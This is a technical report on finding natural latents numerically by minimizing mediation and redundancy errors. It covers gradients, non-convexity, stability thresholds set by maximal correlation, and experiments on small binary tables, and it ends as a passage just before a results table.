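# Finding natural latents by minimizing mediation and redundancy errors numerically

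## Natural latents and their errors

A natural latent is a random variable that accounts for what several other variables have in common, and that an observer can work out from any one of them alone. Temperature is the usual example. Two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so measuring either chunk reveals it, and once the temperature is known, the molecular detail of one chunk barely helps predict that of the other. *Natural Latents*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025), is the main account of the idea, and aims to explain when two minds with different internal models can translate each other's concepts. In nearly every interesting case the two conditions hold only approximately, but the error in each can be measured in bits, so natural latents can be searched for numerically.

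### What counts as a latent

The observables are the variables whose joint distribution is given. They are written X1, ..., Xn, or X and Y when there are two. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) defines a latent Λ as any variable added to the observables by choosing a conditional distribution P(Λ|X,Y). Together, P(X,Y) and P(Λ|X,Y) fix the joint distribution of all three variables.

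This is broader than the everyday idea of a hidden cause. Suppose someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1000 times, and let X be the record of the first 500 rolls and Y the record of the last 500. As a latent, the bias is just the rule that takes a record of 1000 rolls to a posterior distribution over biases, even though we naturally think of it as having produced the rolls. The number of sixes in X, Y itself, and the toss of a coin in another room are also latents. Most latents are of no interest, and the two conditions below pick out the few that are.

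### The quantities involved

The entropy H(X) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) is the average number of bits needed to specify the value of X. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average number still needed by someone who knows Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is how much information knowing Y gives about X. It is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Λ) is how much information knowing Y gives about X for someone who already knows Λ, averaged over the values of Λ.

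The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P||Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), is the expected log-ratio, under P, between a distribution P and an approximation Q. It is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are equal. Total correlation is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of n variables to the product of their marginal distributions. For two variables, it equals their mutual information.

### Mediation and redundancy

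Wentworth and Lorell write each condition as a factorization of the joint distribution. Mediation is the requirement that the observables be independent once one knows Λ:

P(X,Y,Λ) = P(Λ) P(X|Λ) P(Y|Λ)

When the equation fails, one can still compute the three factors on the right from the true distribution and multiply them together. The KL divergence from the true distribution to this product is the mediation error. Writing the true distribution as P(Λ) P(X,Y|Λ) and cancelling P(Λ) leaves

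E[ log P(X,Y|Λ) / (P(X|Λ) P(Y|Λ)) ] = I(X;Y|Λ)

which is the dependence that remains between the observables for someone who knows the latent.

Redundancy is the requirement that either observable alone tell as much about Λ as both together:

P(X,Y,Λ) = P(X,Y) P(Λ|X), and likewise P(X,Y,Λ) = P(X,Y) P(Λ|Y)

The same procedure gives the error for X:

E[ log P(Λ|X,Y) / P(Λ|X) ] = H(Λ|X) − H(Λ|X,Y) = I(Λ;Y|X)

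and, by symmetry, I(Λ;X|Y) for Y. So the KL form and the mutual-information form are two notations for the same three numbers. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), use the second, as does *A visual guide to natural latents*, an introduction for beginners, which sums up the conditions by asking that the latent hold "all and only" the information X and Y share. Mediation is the "all" and redundancy the "only".

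In the guide's simplest case, X and Y each take ten values. They are either both in their lower five values or both in their upper five, and every combination within those halves is equally likely. X and Y therefore share exactly one bit, the label of the half, which we call Λ. Given Λ, X provides no further information about Y, and either X or Y alone determines Λ, so all three errors are zero.

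Every exact case has this block structure. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if there are functions f1 and f2 such that f1(X) always equals f2(Y), and X and Y are independent given that common value. A little noise can break this condition. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives an example in which X is a fair bit and Y copies it, except that one time in a hundred a fresh fair bit replaces the copy. The two still share 0.955 bits, but every combination of values is now possible, so only constants can be computed with certainty from each variable, and no exact natural latent exists. If the noise is raised until Y differs from X one time in ten, they share 0.531 bits, but a latent that mediates exactly must carry at least 0.873 bits about the pair, and one that satisfies redundancy exactly can carry none. Real data nearly always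 look like this, so the errors matter more than the exact conditions.

### How large the errors are for the die

The two batches of rolls are independent given the bias of the die, so the mediation error is zero. Seeing Y after X doubles the data, which roughly halves the posterior variance of each free parameter of the bias. Halving a variance lowers the entropy by half a bit, so the redundancy error I(Λ;Y|X) is about half a bit for a coin, which has one free parameter, and about two and a half bits for a six-sided die, which has five. Longer batches do not reduce this error. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives the same half-bit error for a pair of normally distributed variables whose correlation approaches one, when the latent is their simplest exact mediator.

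The information that the batches share does grow, by half a bit per parameter each time their length doubles. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent in a relative sense, meaning that with long enough batches, the error is small compared with the dependence that the latent explains.

One can also round the bias. Two long batches of rolls will usually give the same coarsely rounded bias, so rounding lowers the redundancy errors. This is why *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, which uses two batches of 1000 rolls, qualifies its claims about the die with "to reasonable precision". Rounding also raises the mediation error, because the batches still share information about where the true bias lies within the rounding interval, so any search for a natural latent has to trade one kind of error against the other.

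### Stochastic and deterministic redundancy

The redundancy condition above is the stochastic one, which allows Λ to contain noise of its own. For example, if Λ is the bias of the die and we add an independent coin toss to it, I(Λ;Y|X) and I(Λ;X|Y) do not change, because neither batch of rolls contains any information about the toss.

Deterministic redundancy is stricter: each observable must pin down the value of Λ. Its errors are the conditional entropies H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y). Wentworth and Lorell fit this into the same scheme of factorizations by asking that X mediate between Λ and a second copy of Λ. Nothing can make a variable independent of its own copy except knowledge of its value, and the KL error of that factorization does reduce to H(Λ|X). Rearranging the formula for the stochastic error shows how the two are related:

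H(Λ|X) = I(Λ;Y|X) + H(Λ|X,Y)

The deterministic error is the stochastic error plus the uncertainty about Λ that remains when both observables are known. The appended coin toss adds one bit to this remaining uncertainty. If Λ is a function of X and Y, no uncertainty remains and the two errors are equal. For the bias of the die, the remaining uncertainty is large because 1000 rolls leave the later digits of the bias almost entirely uncertain, and each further digit included in Λ adds to it.

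A latent with small mediation error is a stochastic natural latent if its stochastic redundancy errors are also small, and a deterministic natural latent if its deterministic redundancy errors are. Every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic, but a stochastic one need not be deterministic. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that if two finite observables have a stochastic natural latent, they also have some deterministic natural latent whose total error is at most a constant factor larger.

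### Weak and strong redundancy

With more than two observables, the mediation error becomes the total correlation of X1, ..., Xn given Λ, and redundancy has a weak and a strong version. Weak redundancy requires any n − 1 of the observables to give as much information about Λ as all n do, so its errors are I(Λ; Xj | all the others), one for each j. Strong redundancy requires the same of each single observable, with errors I(Λ; all the others | Xi). The deterministic versions again replace these redundancy errors with conditional entropies. With two observables, "all but one" and "any one" mean the same thing, so weak and strong redundancy coincide.

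If each of the 1000 rolls is treated as a separate observable, the bias satisfies the weak condition well, because 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate as 1000. It fails the strong condition badly, because a single roll gives very little information about the bias. The two errors also differ widely in a test system from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. The latent there has a standard normal distribution, and the observables are 24 readings of it, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. The weak redundancy error is 0.030 bits, and the strong redundancy error is 2.139 bits.

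Weak redundancy is easier to satisfy, but it guarantees less. The error bounds that Wentworth and Lorell prove get worse as the number of observables grows, so they recommend grouping the observables into a few large chunks. The die rolls, for example, can be split into two batches of 500. A single roll gives very little information about the bias, but either batch gives roughly the same estimate of it. In the system of 24 readings, using two chunks of twelve reduces the strong error from 2.139 bits to about 0.49.

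### Why anyone wants such a latent

The case for natural latents rests on a theorem about translation between agents' models. Two agents, Alice and Bob, may have learned to make the same predictions about X and Y but still have quite different internal models, since many sets of latent variables are compatible with one distribution over the observables. Alice might be a person and Bob an AI system, or both might be physicists, with Bob working a century later with a new theory. Alice would like some assurance that her latent ΛA is a function of Bob's latent ΛB, whatever ΛB turns out to be, so that anyone who knows the state of Bob's model could in principle work out the state of hers.

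Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree exactly on P(X,Y) and that each agent's latent mediates between X and Y. Under those assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if ΛA is a deterministic natural latent.

The "if" half rests on the lemma that any mediator between X and Y determines any variable that X and Y each determine. X and Y can share information only through the mediator ΛB. Both determine ΛA, so they share it, and ΛB must therefore determine it too. For the "only if" half, X and Y are each trivially a mediator between X and Y, so Bob could use either as his latent. A latent that is a function of every latent Bob might use must then be a function of X and also a function of Y, which is deterministic redundancy.

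The result survives approximation. If Bob's latent has mediation error ε_med and Alice's has deterministic redundancy errors of at most ε_red, then

H(ΛA|ΛB) ≤ ε_med + 2 ε_red

The errors in this bound belong to different agents. Alice's mediation error does not appear, so a small right-hand side does not ensure that her latent is worth translating. A constant latent, for example, has no redundancy error and is a function of every variable. Mediation makes ΛA informative. When both latents are natural, the bound applies in both directions, and each agent's latent nearly determines the other's.

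Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1000 times and notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), then flips it 1000 more times. Her first median is a function of the first batch, so the redundancy error for that batch is zero. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median on average. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6 percent of the time and leaves about one bit of uncertainty. The true bias mediates exactly between the batches, so by the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's first median. Counting the two redundancy errors separately,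 instead of doubling the larger, lowers this bound to 0.058 bits.

Stochastic natural latents give a weaker guarantee. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell proved that Bob's latent carries all the information about the observables that Alice's does, but it need not determine the rest of ΛA, which may be noise. That version also requires the two latents to be independent given the observables, because the noise in Alice's latent could otherwise be related to Bob's latent in a way that X and Y do not account for. Alice can always ensure this independence by resampling her latent from P(ΛA|X,Y), but the extra condition makes the result more awkward to use, and the September version requires deterministic redundancy instead.

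### Finding a latent nobody has guessed

In all of these examples, someone already had a latent in mind, such as the temperature or the bias, and then checked that it met the conditions. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* opens with the harder problem of finding a natural latent in a model when nobody knows in advance what it is. A procedure for this would take a distribution over the observables and return a conditional distribution P(Λ|X1,...,Xn) with small errors. It should also indicate when no good latent exists, which is the case for many distributions.

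That post builds a latent directly, by redrawing every observable from its distribution given the others. The alternative is to treat the conditional distribution of Λ given X and Y as a table of adjustable numbers. If X, Y and Λ each take two values, the table has four free entries, which are the probabilities that Λ = 1 for each pair of values of X and Y. All three errors are explicit functions of these entries, so an optimizer can start from random entries and adjust them gradually to reduce the sum of the errors.

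## The loss function, its gradient and why it is not convex

Suppose X and Y each take finitely many values and the whole table of probabilities P(x,y) is available. The adjustable table for the latent then has one entry P(λ|x,y) for each cell (x,y) and each possible value λ of Λ. Those values only serve to tell the states of Λ apart, so they are just labels. In every cell the entries must be non-negative and sum to one. An optimizer that adjusted them directly could break both rules. The usual remedy is to let it adjust unrestricted numbers θ(λ,x,y) and to turn these into probabilities with a softmax:

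P(λ|x,y) = exp θ(λ,x,y) / Σλ′ exp θ(λ′,x,y)

The number of labels has to be fixed in advance. A proof in *Extended Gray-Wyner System with Complementary Causal Side Information* (2017) implies that |X|·|Y| + 2 labels are always enough, where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of values that X and Y can take. A latent with that many labels can achieve any combination of I(X;Λ), I(Y;Λ) and I(X,Y;Λ) that is possible with more labels, and these three numbers determine all the errors. For two binary observables this means six labels, although most experiments use two.

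The loss is a weighted sum of the three errors:

L = wM I(X;Y|Λ) + wX I(Λ;Y|X) + wY I(Λ;X|Y)

With all weights equal to one, it is the total error. Each error can be rewritten in terms of what Λ tells about X, about Y and about the pair:

I(Λ;Y|X) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Λ)

I(Λ;X|Y) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(Y;Λ)

I(X;Y|Λ) = I(X;Y) + I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Λ) − I(Y;Λ)

The third identity appears in *On the Duality of Additivity and Tensorization* (2015), in a different problem. Adding all three gives

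total error = I(X;Y) + 3 I(X,Y;Λ) − 2 I(X;Λ) − 2 I(Y;Λ)

The first term is the total error of a constant latent, and the other three give the effect of putting information into Λ. A bit that X and Y each reveal counts in all three, so including it lowers the total error by one bit (3 − 2 − 2). A bit that only X reveals raises it by one. A bit that neither reveals alone, such as whether two independent coin tosses agree, raises it by three.

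### The gradient

The errors are sums of terms of the form u ln u, so they are easy to differentiate. The redundancy error for X, for example, is

I(Λ;Y|X) = Σ P(x,y) P(λ|x,y) ln P(λ|x,y) − Σ P(x) P(λ|x) ln P(λ|x)

The derivative of u ln u is ln u + 1. Raising the entry P(λ|x,y) by a small amount raises P(x)P(λ|x) by P(x,y) times that amount. The first sum therefore contributes P(x,y)[ln P(λ|x,y) + 1] to the derivative and the second contributes −P(x,y)[ln P(λ|x) + 1]. The ones cancel. The same cancellation happens for the other two errors, and the three derivatives with respect to P(λ|x,y) are

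P(x,y) ln[ P(λ|x,y) / P(λ|x) ] for I(Λ;Y|X)

P(x,y) ln[ P(λ|x,y) / P(λ|y) ] for I(Λ;X|Y)

P(x,y) ln[ P(x,y|λ) / (P(x|λ) P(y|λ)) ] for I(X;Y|Λ)

These are the same log-ratios whose averages define the errors. Treating the denominators as fixed gives the right gradient, even though they also depend on the entries. This works because each denominator comes from the closest distribution that satisfies the condition exactly, and shifting the closest distribution slightly doesn't change the divergence to first order.

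Let R(λ,x,y) be the weighted sum of the three log-ratios, so that the loss is the average of R. In terms of the softmax parameters, the gradient is

∂L/∂θ(λ,x,y) = P(x,y) P(λ|x,y) [ R(λ,x,y) − R̄(x,y) ]

where R̄(x,y) is the average of R over the labels in that cell. Gradient descent thus makes a label less likely in the cells where its R is above average. The two factors in front have practical effects. Cells that rarely occur change slowly, and so do entries close to zero. Near a deterministic latent nearly every entry is close to zero or one, so the gradient in θ is small there and an optimizer can appear to have converged when it has only slowed down.

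### First-order conditions

Wentworth and Lorell worked out the conditions for an optimum in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post of August 2025. They were interested in Pareto-optimal latents, meaning those for which no error can fall without another rising. To find them they minimized a weighted sum of the errors, which is legitimate because tossing a coin to choose between two latents, and recording the toss, makes the set of achievable errors convex. They then added a Lagrange multiplier ν(x,y) for the rule that the entries in each cell sum to one, and a multiplier μ(λ,x,y) ≥ 0 for the rule that no entry is negative. In the notation used here, the condition is

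P(x,y) R(λ,x,y) = ν(x,y) + μ(λ,x,y)

where μ can differ from zero only if P(λ|x,y) = 0. So all the labels that actually occur in a cell must have the same value of R there.

For the unweighted total error, this can be solved for the entry itself. Substituting the definitions into R gives

R = ln[ P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y)) ] + 3 ln P(λ|x,y) + ln P(λ) − 2 ln P(λ|x) − 2 ln P(λ|y)

The first term is the same for every label, so if every label occurs in the cell, the condition becomes

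P(λ|x,y) ∝ [ P(λ|x)² P(λ|y)² / P(λ) ]^(1/3)

This makes it easy to check a candidate latent and, in small cases, to find one. It does not give the latent directly, because the right-hand side depends on the same entries.

Take the two fair bits from the previous section that differ one time in ten. Suppose Λ is 1 with probability a when both bits are 1, with probability 1 − a when both are 0, and with probability 1/2 when they differ. Then P(Λ=1|X=1) = 0.9a + 0.05, the same holds for Y, and the condition reduces to

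a / (1 − a) = [ (0.9a + 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.9a) ]^(4/3)

One solution is a = 1/2, which makes Λ a coin toss independent of both bits. This latent has the same stochastic errors as one that never changes, so it also counts as a constant latent here. Another solution, a ≈ 0.957, gives a noisy latent with a total error of about 0.27 bits, much lower than the copy latent's 0.47 bits or the constant latent's 0.53.

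The better solution is noisy because, when P(x,y) has no zeros, a little noise lowers the total error of the copy latent Λ = X. In one cell, giving a small probability ε to the label that belongs to the other value of X changes the error by about −P(x,y) ε ln(1/ε), plus terms proportional to ε. For small enough ε the logarithmic term dominates, so the error falls. The noise makes Λ a little harder to infer from X, but it lowers the error by more than that because it makes Λ less dependent on X.

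The same argument applies to every other latent with zeros in it. If a label occurs anywhere in a row or column of the table, giving it a small probability in the remaining cells of that row or column lowers the loss, provided both redundancy errors have positive weight. So at a local minimum, every label in use must occur in every cell. The constant latent is therefore the only deterministic latent that can be a local minimum.

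This helps to explain something that Wentworth and Lorell saw in their own experiments. Their proof used latents that satisfy one redundancy condition exactly, for example P(λ|x,y) = P(λ|x). They argued from the first-order conditions that in a Pareto-optimal latent of this kind, any two labels that can occur with the same value of X must give the same distribution over X. One can then merge such labels without loss until Λ is a function of X. In the comments they added that Pareto-optimal latents in general need not have this property, and that the latents they had optimized numerically often lacked it. On a table without zeros, this is what one should expect. Every label occurs in every cell, so all of them overlap, but their distributions over X differ whenever the latent is informative. (The proof itself failed at a different step, which replaced a latent with a resampled one.)

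An informative latent with one redundancy error at exactly zero also cannot minimize the loss on such a table if both redundancy errors have positive, finite weights, however large the weight on the zero error. It may still be Pareto-optimal, since lowering the other errors would make the zero error positive.

### Which errors are convex

A function is convex if its value at a mixture of two points is never above the same mixture of its values at those points. Convexity would make the search easy, because every local minimum of a convex loss is global. We mix two latents by averaging their tables entry by entry, which is equivalent to tossing a coin to choose between them and not recording which one was chosen.

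Both redundancy errors are convex. The error for X is the KL divergence from P(x,y)P(λ|x,y) to P(x,y)P(λ|x). Both distributions are linear in the entries of P(λ|x,y), the second because P(λ|x) = Σy P(y|x)P(λ|x,y). KL divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, so the error is convex. Harwood and Gillen tried to use this fact to bound the error of a stochastic latent from below. Since one can often write a stochastic latent as a mixture of deterministic ones, they hoped to relate its error to the errors of the deterministic ones. However, convexity gives only an upper bound on the mixture's error.

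They also noted that the argument does not extend to mediation, because the second distribution there is P(x,λ)P(y,λ)/P(λ), which is not linear in the entries. A small example shows that the mediation error is not convex. Let X be a fair bit and let Y depend on it. The latents Λ = X and Λ = 1 − X both have zero mediation error, because knowing either one reveals X. Averaging their tables gives a probability of 1/2 in every cell, which is a constant latent with a mediation error of I(X;Y).

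The mediation error is not concave either. If X and Y are independent fair bits, one latent can record whether they agree and another can record the same thing with the labels swapped. Each has a mediation error of one bit, because knowing whether the bits agree makes it possible to work out one from the other. The average of the two latents is again a constant latent, with a mediation error of zero. The identity for I(X;Y|Λ) explains both examples. The three mutual information terms in it that involve Λ are all convex in the entries, but one is added and two are subtracted, so whether the error curves upward or downward depends on the table and the direction of movement.

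The deterministic redundancy errors, H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y), are concave in the entries, so they tend to push a latent toward the corners of the parameter space, where every entry is zero or one. The deterministic total error equals the stochastic total error plus 2H(Λ|X,Y). Adding a small probability ε of another label to one cell of a copy latent lowers the stochastic total by about P(x,y) ε ln(1/ε), but raises 2H(Λ|X,Y) by twice as much. The copy latent is therefore a local minimum of the deterministic total error.

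On a table without zeros, the same holds for every function of X alone and every function of Y alone. An observable with ten values can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, and each is a separate local minimum if the latent has enough labels. An optimizer working on the deterministic errors will therefore often stop at the first grouping it reaches. For small tables, it is safer to enumerate the deterministic latents and compare their errors.

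### Why a convex loss would not work

A convex loss can find natural latents only if it treats some labels differently from others. Replacing the mediation error with another function that treats all labels alike would therefore not make the problem convex.

Swapping the labels of a latent does not change the information it carries about X and Y, so a sensible loss should not change either. If the loss were also convex, averaging a latent's table over all k! permutations of its k labels could not raise the loss. This average gives every label probability 1/k in every cell, so it is a constant latent. A constant latent would therefore minimize the loss for every distribution of X and Y, however strongly they depend on each other.

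The constant latent brings both redundancy errors to zero. Only a term that is not convex can pull the search away from the constant latent, and the mediation error is the one term in the total error that can do this.

The symmetry also gives each informative minimum equivalent copies. With two labels, the example's minimum at a ≈ 0.957 has a copy at a ≈ 0.043, and the constant latent lies exactly halfway between them. These copies are harmless because an optimizer can settle in any of them. Distinct local minima are a more serious problem, and Harwood and Gillen found many of them as their tables grew.

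### When the constant latent is a local minimum

The constant latent satisfies the first-order conditions on every table, so whether an optimizer can move away from it depends on how the loss curves there. This matters in practice because the most natural starting point for a softmax, with every θ close to zero, is close to a constant latent. The following derivation is new to this report, though each step is standard.

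With two labels, a latent close to constant can be written as

P(Λ=1|x,y) = 1/2 + ε g(x,y)

where ε is small and the function g gives the tilt in each cell. The entropy of a bit with probability 1/2 + δ is ln 2 − 2δ² nats, to second order in δ. Subtracting the average entropy of Λ in each cell from its overall entropy gives

I(X,Y;Λ) ≈ 2ε² Var(g)

If only X is known, the tilt is the average of g given X. The same step then gives I(X;Λ) ≈ 2ε² Var(E[g|X]), and likewise for Y. Putting these into the formula for the total error gives

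total error ≈ I(X;Y) + 2ε² [ 3 Var(g) − 2 Var(E[g|X]) − 2 Var(E[g|Y]) ]

There is no first-order term in ε, which confirms that the constant latent is a stationary point. It is a local minimum with respect to such tilts if the bracket is positive for every non-constant g.

The answer depends on the maximal correlation ρm between X and Y, which is the largest ordinary correlation between f(X) and h(Y) over all real-valued functions f and h. It is zero when X and Y are independent and one when some non-constant function of X equals a function of Y. *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues, 2013) describes it as the cosine of the angle between the space of mean-zero functions of X and the space of mean-zero functions of Y. For a finite table, the paper also gives ρm as the second-largest singular value of the matrix with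 entries P(x,y)/√(P(x)P(y)).

The geometric description is the useful one here. Subtracting its mean from g changes none of the variances, so assume the mean is zero. Then Var(g) is the squared length of g, and taking the average given X projects g onto the space of functions of X. The question is how long the projections onto the two spaces can be together. For two lines at an angle φ, the best choice is a vector halfway between them. Each of its projections has a squared length of cos²(φ/2) times that of the vector, and the two add up to 1 + cos φ. The same bound holds for the two spaces of functions, with ρm in place of cos φ:

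Var(E[g|X]) + Var(E[g|Y]) ≤ (1 + ρm) Var(g)

The bracket is therefore at least (1 − 2ρm) Var(g), and the halfway tilt g = f(X) + h(Y) reaches this bound when f and h are the maximally correlated pair, scaled to equal variance. So the constant latent is stable against small tilts when the maximal correlation is below 1/2. When it is above 1/2, the halfway tilt lowers the total error and the constant latent is a saddle point. Tilting every cell by the same amount doesn't change the total error, since it only turns one constant latent into another. The threshold is the same with more labels or with unequally likely labels, provided each starts with positive probability.

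For two fair bits, the maximal correlation is the ordinary correlation ρ, as *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019) states for this source. If the bits differ with probability e, then ρ = 1 − 2e, and the threshold is at e = 1/4, where the two bits have 0.19 bits of mutual information. The halfway tilt raises the probability of Λ = 1 above one half when both bits are 1, lowers it below one half when both are 0, and leaves it at one half when they differ. The noisy latent for e = 0.1 has the same pattern.

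Harwood and Gillen reached a threshold by a different route. They used a family of binary distributions with a parameter α, where α = 0 means perfect correlation and α = 1 means independence. They computed the second derivatives of the total error symbolically and found that the constant latent is a local minimum for α above 1/3. If the table is proportional to

[[1, α], [α, 1]]

then ρ = (1 − α)/(1 + α), which equals 1/2 exactly at α = 1/3. The table very probably does have this form. Under it, the copy latent and the constant latent have equal total errors at α ≈ 0.12, and Harwood and Gillen saw their best deterministic latent switch between the two at around 0.1. The obvious alternative, in which Y is a copy of X that a fresh coin toss replaces with probability α, would put the switch at 0.22 and the stability threshold at 1/2. In their 2026 post, where the parameter represents the correlation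 between X and Y, the constant latent is the best one they found over the first half of the range, which also fits a threshold of ρ = 1/2.

If the redundancy errors keep a weight of one and the mediation error has weight w, the same calculation shows that the threshold becomes 1/(1 + w). Tripling the weight on mediation from one to three therefore lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/4. For any dependent pair, a large enough weight makes the constant latent unstable, but the optimizer then finds latents with larger redundancy errors.

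A closely related machine learning method, the information bottleneck, has the same kind of threshold. It minimizes I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z) to find a representation Z of X that keeps much of the information about Y but little else about X. In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) show that a representation independent of X is always a stationary point. They expand the objective to second order around that point to find conditions under which moving away from it lowers the objective. In terms of the maximal correlation ρm, the condition is β > 1/ρm².

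They also saw the effect in a neural network trained to distinguish images of the digits 0 and 1 after a fifth of the labels had been flipped. Its accuracy was no better than guessing below β = 3.25 and rose sharply above it. If the two digits are equally common and the images identify them perfectly, the formula puts the threshold at about 2.8, so the network left the trivial solution at a somewhat higher β than the formula requires. Similarly, a search for natural latents that keeps returning a constant may be working correctly, with loss weights that make the constant latent stable.

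### Rare labels

The stability threshold applies to small tilts of labels that already have positive probability everywhere. It does not cover adding a new label that is rare overall but concentrated in a few cells. The expansion assumes small tilts, and the distribution of X and Y given such a label may differ greatly from their overall distribution, however rare the label is.

Overlooking this distinction has caused mistakes before. In an analysis of investment with side information, Elza Erkip and Thomas Cover claimed that if a variable U depends on Y only through X, then I(U;Y) is at most ρm² I(U;X). Anantharam and colleagues found a counterexample with ρm² = 0.6, in which a suitable U makes the ratio I(U;Y)/I(U;X) equal to 0.611. As they made one value of U rarer, the ratio rose toward 0.632. They traced the error to a Taylor expansion around a point where some probabilities can be zero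 and the derivative is infinite. In their problem, the curvature of a certain function at P determines the maximal correlation. The correct constant depends on whether that function touches its lower convex envelope at P, which requires comparing P with distant distributions as well as nearby ones.

For natural latents, the effect of a rare label can be calculated directly. Suppose a new label has a small total probability s, and let r(x,y) be the distribution of X and Y given that label. To first order in s, the total error changes by

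s [ 3 D(r||P) − 2 D(rX||PX) − 2 D(rY||PY) ]

where rX and rY are the marginal distributions of r, and PX and PY those of P. If the label occurs in only one cell (x,y), the bracket is ln[ P(x)²P(y)² / P(x,y)³ ]. Marking a single cell therefore lowers the total error whenever P(x,y)³ is greater than P(x)²P(y)².

Rare events easily meet this condition when they tend to occur together. Suppose two alarms each sound on one day in a thousand, and when one sounds, the other also sounds 40 percent of the time. Their maximal correlation is about 0.40, so the constant latent is stable against small tilts. Its total error is 0.0032 bits. A latent that records whether both alarms sounded has a total error of 0.0019 bits, nearly 40 percent less. An optimizer that starts close to the constant latent would return to it and miss the better one, even though a search should find variables like "both alarms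 sounded". Starting from several very different latents, including some with rare labels, makes this failure less likely.

To be sure that no latent of any kind beats the constant one, one has to rule out a negative value for the part of the total error that depends on Λ. That means showing that

I(X,Y;Λ) ≥ (2/3) I(X;Λ) + (2/3) I(Y;Λ)

for every latent. Information theorists have studied inequalities of this form with general coefficients λ1 and λ2 in place of the two-thirds. *Phi-Entropic Measures of Correlation* (2016) describes the set of coefficients for which the inequality always holds, known as the hypercontractivity ribbon, and credits Chandra Nair with the surprising discovery that this set, first defined through inequalities between functions of X and Y, can be expressed in terms of mutual information. The constant latent is a global minimum of the total error exactly when the point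 (2/3, 2/3) belongs to the ribbon. It is enough to check latents with two labels, so if any latent beats the constant one, some binary latent does too.

For two fair bits with correlation ρ, a classical theorem of Aline Bonami and William Beckner shows that the ribbon consists of exactly the pairs of coefficients between zero and one that satisfy (1/λ1 − 1)(1/λ2 − 1) ≥ ρ². At (2/3, 2/3) the left-hand side is 1/4, so the constant latent is a global minimum whenever ρ is at most 1/2. The same holds for two normally distributed variables. In these symmetric cases, latents with rare labels therefore cannot do better than the constant latent when ρ is at most 1/2. Harwood and Gillen believed that the latents they had found for fair bits were globally optimal but had only shown that they were local minima. The theorem proves global optimality for correlations up to 1/2, where their candidate is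 the constant latent.

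## Experiments with two small observables

Harwood and Gillen began their experiments after finding the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 proof. The proof was supposed to show that any stochastic natural latent can be turned into a deterministic one that is nearly as good. The flaw left open whether the claim was true, and they could at least search numerically for a counterexample.

Harwood and Gillen fix a table P(X,Y) and optimize P(Λ|X,Y) twice, once to minimize the stochastic total error and once to minimize the deterministic total error. They then divide the deterministic total by the stochastic one. This ratio is never below one, because each deterministic redundancy error is at least as large as its stochastic counterpart. If the ratio were unbounded across tables, the claim would be false. In most of their runs X, Y and Λ were all binary, so the optimizer had four entries to adjust.

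### Constant and copy latents

Two simple kinds of deterministic latent are available for every table. One is the constant latent, whose only error is the mediation error I(X;Y).

The other is the copy latent, which equals one of the observables. If Λ = X, then X determines Λ, and X and Y are independent given Λ because no uncertainty about X remains. The only error is the uncertainty about X given Y, which is H(X|Y). If Λ = Y, the only error is H(Y|X).

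Each of these latents has a single nonzero error, so its largest error and its total error are the same number. Some deterministic latent therefore always achieves a total error of

min[ I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X) ]

The copy latents have low error when X and Y nearly determine each other, and the constant latent has low error when X and Y are nearly independent. The bound is worst between these two cases.

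Harwood and Gillen also looked at latents that are functions of X and Y together. Someone who knows X needs only Y to compute such a latent, so H(Λ|X) is at most H(Y|X), and likewise H(Λ|Y) is at most H(X|Y). They wrongly give I(X;Y) as these latents' worst-case mediation error. The earlier latent that records whether two independent fair bits agree has a mediation error of one bit, although I(X;Y) is zero. The bounds above don't depend on this claim.

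Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012) had already studied the same three errors in cryptography, in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*. They plot each latent as a point in three dimensions, with its two stochastic redundancy errors and its mediation error as coordinates. Their "region of tension" consists of the achievable points and every point whose errors are all at least as large as those of some achievable point. This region is convex, and it contains the origin if and only if the pair has an exact natural latent. The constant latent and the two copy latents lie on the three axes. Choosing among these three at random and recording the choice in the latent reaches only the flat triangle between their points, so a latent with lower total error than all three must lie below the triangle.

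### Two fair bits

For their main graph, Harwood and Gillen gave both X and Y probability 1/2 of each value. One number δ then fixes the table:

[[1/4 + δ, 1/4 − δ], [1/4 − δ, 1/4 + δ]]

The bits differ with probability e = 1/2 − 2δ, and their correlation is 4δ. The optimizer found deterministic latents whose lowest error stayed close to the bound over the whole range. The best latent was a copy of one observable when the bits were strongly correlated and a constant otherwise.

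A comment under *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, written by the AI model Claude Opus 5, contains a proof that no deterministic latent does better than the bound for fair bits. Suppose Λ is a function of X and Y, and two cells in the same row or column have different labels. Someone who knows only that row or column can't tell which label applies, and this adds h(e)/2 to the redundancy errors, where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The table's four pairs of neighbouring cells form a ring. If a latent uses more than one label, the label must change at least twice around the ring, so the total error is at least h(e), which is exactly the copy latent's total error.

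The following table gives the errors in bits for several values of e. The stochastic column comes from solving the first-order condition derived earlier.

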